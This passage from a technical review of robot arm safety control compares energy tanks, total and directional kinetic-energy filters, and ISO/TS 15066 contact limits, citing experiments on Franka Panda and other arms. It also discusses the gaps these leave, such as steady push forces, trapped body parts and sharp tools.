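Friction lowers $K$, which lets the motors add more energy. This is the opposite of friction's effect on a tank. A robot with this filter could wipe a table all day without moving fast. But the filter doesn't limit the total energy the robot delivers, so it doesn't make an arbitrary policy passive.

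In tests on the Panda, the virtual spring's anchor jumped back and forth by 40 cm. The arm's energy reached 2.3 J without the filter, and the filter held it to 1 J. In the string test, the filter removed the excess energy, but at $\eta = 50$ per second the arm briefly exceeded the limit. Califano and colleagues attribute the overshoot to motors that couldn't follow the torque command quickly enough.

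A person pushing the arm adds power $P_{\text{ext}}$ that the condition doesn't include. If the motion settles at a constant energy, $K$ exceeds the limit by $P_{\text{ext}}/\eta$. A 10 W push gives an excess of 0.2 J at $\eta = 50$ and 1 J at $\eta = 10$, so the lower $\eta$, though more cautious in free motion, allows a larger excess during a push. Adding an estimate of the outside force reduced the excess in the experiments but didn't eliminate it.

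### Counting only motion towards the contact

A limit on total kinetic energy also slows the robot when it moves sideways or away from a person. Zanella and colleagues, in their study of directional limits, count only the energy of the hand's motion towards an expected contact. If $v_d$ is the hand's speed in that direction and $m_d$ its effective mass there, they limit

$$K_{d+} = \tfrac12m_d\,\max(v_d, 0)^2.$$

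They ran four experiments on a Panda:

- **Reaching forward with a limit of 0.05 J.** The hand reached 0.14 m/s with a limit on total energy and 0.56 m/s with the directional limit, compared with 0.61 m/s without a filter.
- **Changing the protected direction.** The same reach peaked at 0.57 m/s when the expected contact was off to the side, and at 0.51 m/s when it was on the diagonal.
- **Moving in a circle.** The filter held the energy of motion towards the contact near 0.05 J, compared with a peak of 0.16 J without it. The arm could exceed 0.05 J while retreating.
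- **Touching a soft object with a limit of 0.25 J.** The estimated peak force fell from 13.4 to 10.3 N. In both trials, a steady force of about 9 N remained after the impact.

The fourfold gain in the first experiment is in the hand's overall speed. The approach energy was about 0.05 J with the directional limit and below 0.01 J with the total limit, so for the same effective mass, the hand approached the contact at least 2.2 times as fast with the directional limit. The arm's total kinetic energy reached 1.56 J, about 30 times the directional limit, so someone standing in an unexpected place would have much less protection.

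Besides a model of the arm, the filter needs the direction of the expected contact, which Zanella and colleagues set in advance. A robot in a shared workspace would have to estimate that direction from sensors, perhaps for several people at once, and its elbow can hit someone even if its hand is moving away. A limit on total energy is therefore better when the direction is unknown.

### Why make a safe command passive?

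Califano and colleagues describe a circular pattern in work on robot safety. An engineer adds a safety rule to a passive controller, the rule breaks passivity, and the engineer then adds a tank to restore it. They ask why a command already designed to be safe should also be made passive with a tank.

Some safety rules don't break passivity. Califano, Zanella and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers*, calculate how much power a safety filter adds or removes. A limit on kinetic energy only removes energy, even if the limit tightens as the arm approaches a fixed obstacle. A filter that enforces a minimum energy, for example to keep a rhythmic motion going, has to add energy. A passive controller that needs only a kinetic-energy limit therefore stays passive when filtered and doesn't need a tank.

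The directional filter doesn't have this property in general. For example, an arm might have two joints with inertias of 1 and 0.1 kg·m², turning at 2 and −1 rad/s, and the hand's approach speed in m/s might be the sum of the joint speeds. The same torque changes the approach speed ten times as much when applied to the light joint, so the smallest correction might be −0.1 N·m on the heavy joint and −1 N·m on the light one. This slows the hand's approach, but because the light joint is already turning backwards, it also adds energy to the arm at a rate of $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$ W. Weighting the size of the correction by the inverse of the inertia would prevent this, because the correction would then be a force directly opposing the approach.

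A neural policy generally isn't passive, so a filter that only removes energy has no passivity to preserve. The remaining question is whether passivity adds any protection once the robot's speed is safe.

Benzi and colleagues argue that ISO/TS 15066 limits the energy exchanged in a contact but doesn't analyze whether the contact is stable, and that an unstable contact could hurt someone. Suppose a faulty policy makes a 4 kg robot hand bounce against a person's forearm, with kinetic energy limited to 0.5 J. Every blow stays within that limit, but the motors can restore the speed after each one, so the bouncing can continue indefinitely. If each blow drains 0.5 J from an energy tank that starts with 10 J and is never refilled, the bouncing stops after about 20 blows.

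The two limits address different failures, but 20 blows is still a lot. Passivity guarantees that the motors' energy runs out, but it doesn't guarantee that the contact settles quickly, which requires damping. The simulation by Benzi and colleagues covered only free motion, so it didn't test contact stability.

Restoring passivity can also make a robot less safe. If a person walks towards a stationary arm, a braking filter can't move the arm out of the way. Retreating takes energy, and an empty tank could block it, just as Benzi and Secchi's tank weakened a repulsive force when the tank's energy was near its lower limit. A protective movement therefore needs its own energy reserve, like the protective switch in the massage robot. The circularity objection is convincing for a passive controller with a filter that only brakes, but much weaker for an untrusted policy in contact with unknown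 objects.

### How well founded the limits are

The link between impact energy and tissue compression is the best-founded part of the ISO calculation. Benzi and colleagues criticize it for assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't rebound. The review by Zanella and colleagues shows that the assumption is unnecessary. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound, so a rebound doesn't change the limit. The model still simplifies the robot and the body to two masses and a linear spring.

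The pain thresholds have a narrower basis, largely slow pressure tests on 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. For brief contacts, the specification doubles the limits, except on the face and skull. Pain usually begins before injury, which makes the thresholds cautious, but the specification leaves them open to revision. Limits based directly on injury energy can't readily replace them, because most of the data come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which reveal little about mild injuries.

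The limits are less protective for trapped body parts. The specification lowers the permitted force for long contacts, but its formula still assumes that the body part can recoil. For a 0.6 kg hand and a 5.5 kg robot, the factor $1 + m_R/m_H$ is about 10, so the formula permits about ten times as much kinetic energy as it would for an immobile hand.

Another weak point is the specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, so it can be higher or lower.

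In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested the contact model by driving four commercial arms into a force-measuring device that couldn't recoil. For a trapped hand, they chose speeds at which the model predicted 280 N, but a Techman TM5 produced 427 N. In the back test, the model predicted 420 N and a Franka arm produced only 191 N. Even when the model used the Franka's posture-dependent mass, the arm produced 413 N in the hand test instead of the predicted 280 N. The researchers recommend measuring the forces and recording them in maps that engineers can use to choose a speed.

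A wrapper that doesn't detect which body part is nearby has to use the strictest contact limit. For a Panda, the review by Zanella and colleagues gives an average limit of 2.2 m/s for brief contact with a hand that can recoil. If the robot might trap someone's face, the limit is about 0.10 m/s, or roughly 0.03 J of kinetic energy, with the specification's mass estimate. The tanks in the blind-maze experiments started with 4 to 10 J, over a hundred times as much. Those budgets may suit the task, but they don't keep impact energy within the contact limit for a trapped face.

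### What a tank leaves uncovered

A tank needs a separate kinetic-energy filter whenever its budget exceeds the impact limit for the body parts within reach. The filter also has to count kinetic energy that didn't come from the tank, such as the energy the robot's arm gains when it falls.

Neither layer limits the force of a steady push. Before the string came loose, the Panda pulled with 50 N while its kinetic energy was zero and its motors did no work. PaCo-VLA's random proposals likewise produced unsafe forces without violating passivity. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau, 2026) limits the energy in the controller's virtual spring as well as the arm's kinetic energy. A 200 N/m spring limited to 0.15 J can't push with more than about 7.7 N. In a simulation with a humanoid's arm and a limit of 1.5 J,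 this controller took 3.21 s to settle at a new position, compared with 2.09 s for an ordinary one.

A policy that outputs torques has no virtual spring, so its wrapper needs a direct limit on contact force. Limits on individual joint torques may not be enough, because a nearly straight arm can turn a small torque into a large force. If the robot might trap someone, it also needs a way to release them, since a stopped robot can keep pressing on them.

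Sharp tools need a limit on pressure. A force of 10 N spread over a square centimetre is mild, but through a tip of one square millimetre it produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm². Saqib and colleagues warn that limiting energy doesn't necessarily prevent punctures. A wrapper that receives only torques and joint positions can't distinguish a sponge from a knife in the gripper, so enforcing a pressure limit requires information about the tool or a guard that covers the blade.

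The order of the layers also matters. If the kinetic-energy filter comes last, the tank has to meter the filtered torques. If the tank comes last and zeroes every torque when empty, it also cancels the filter's braking.
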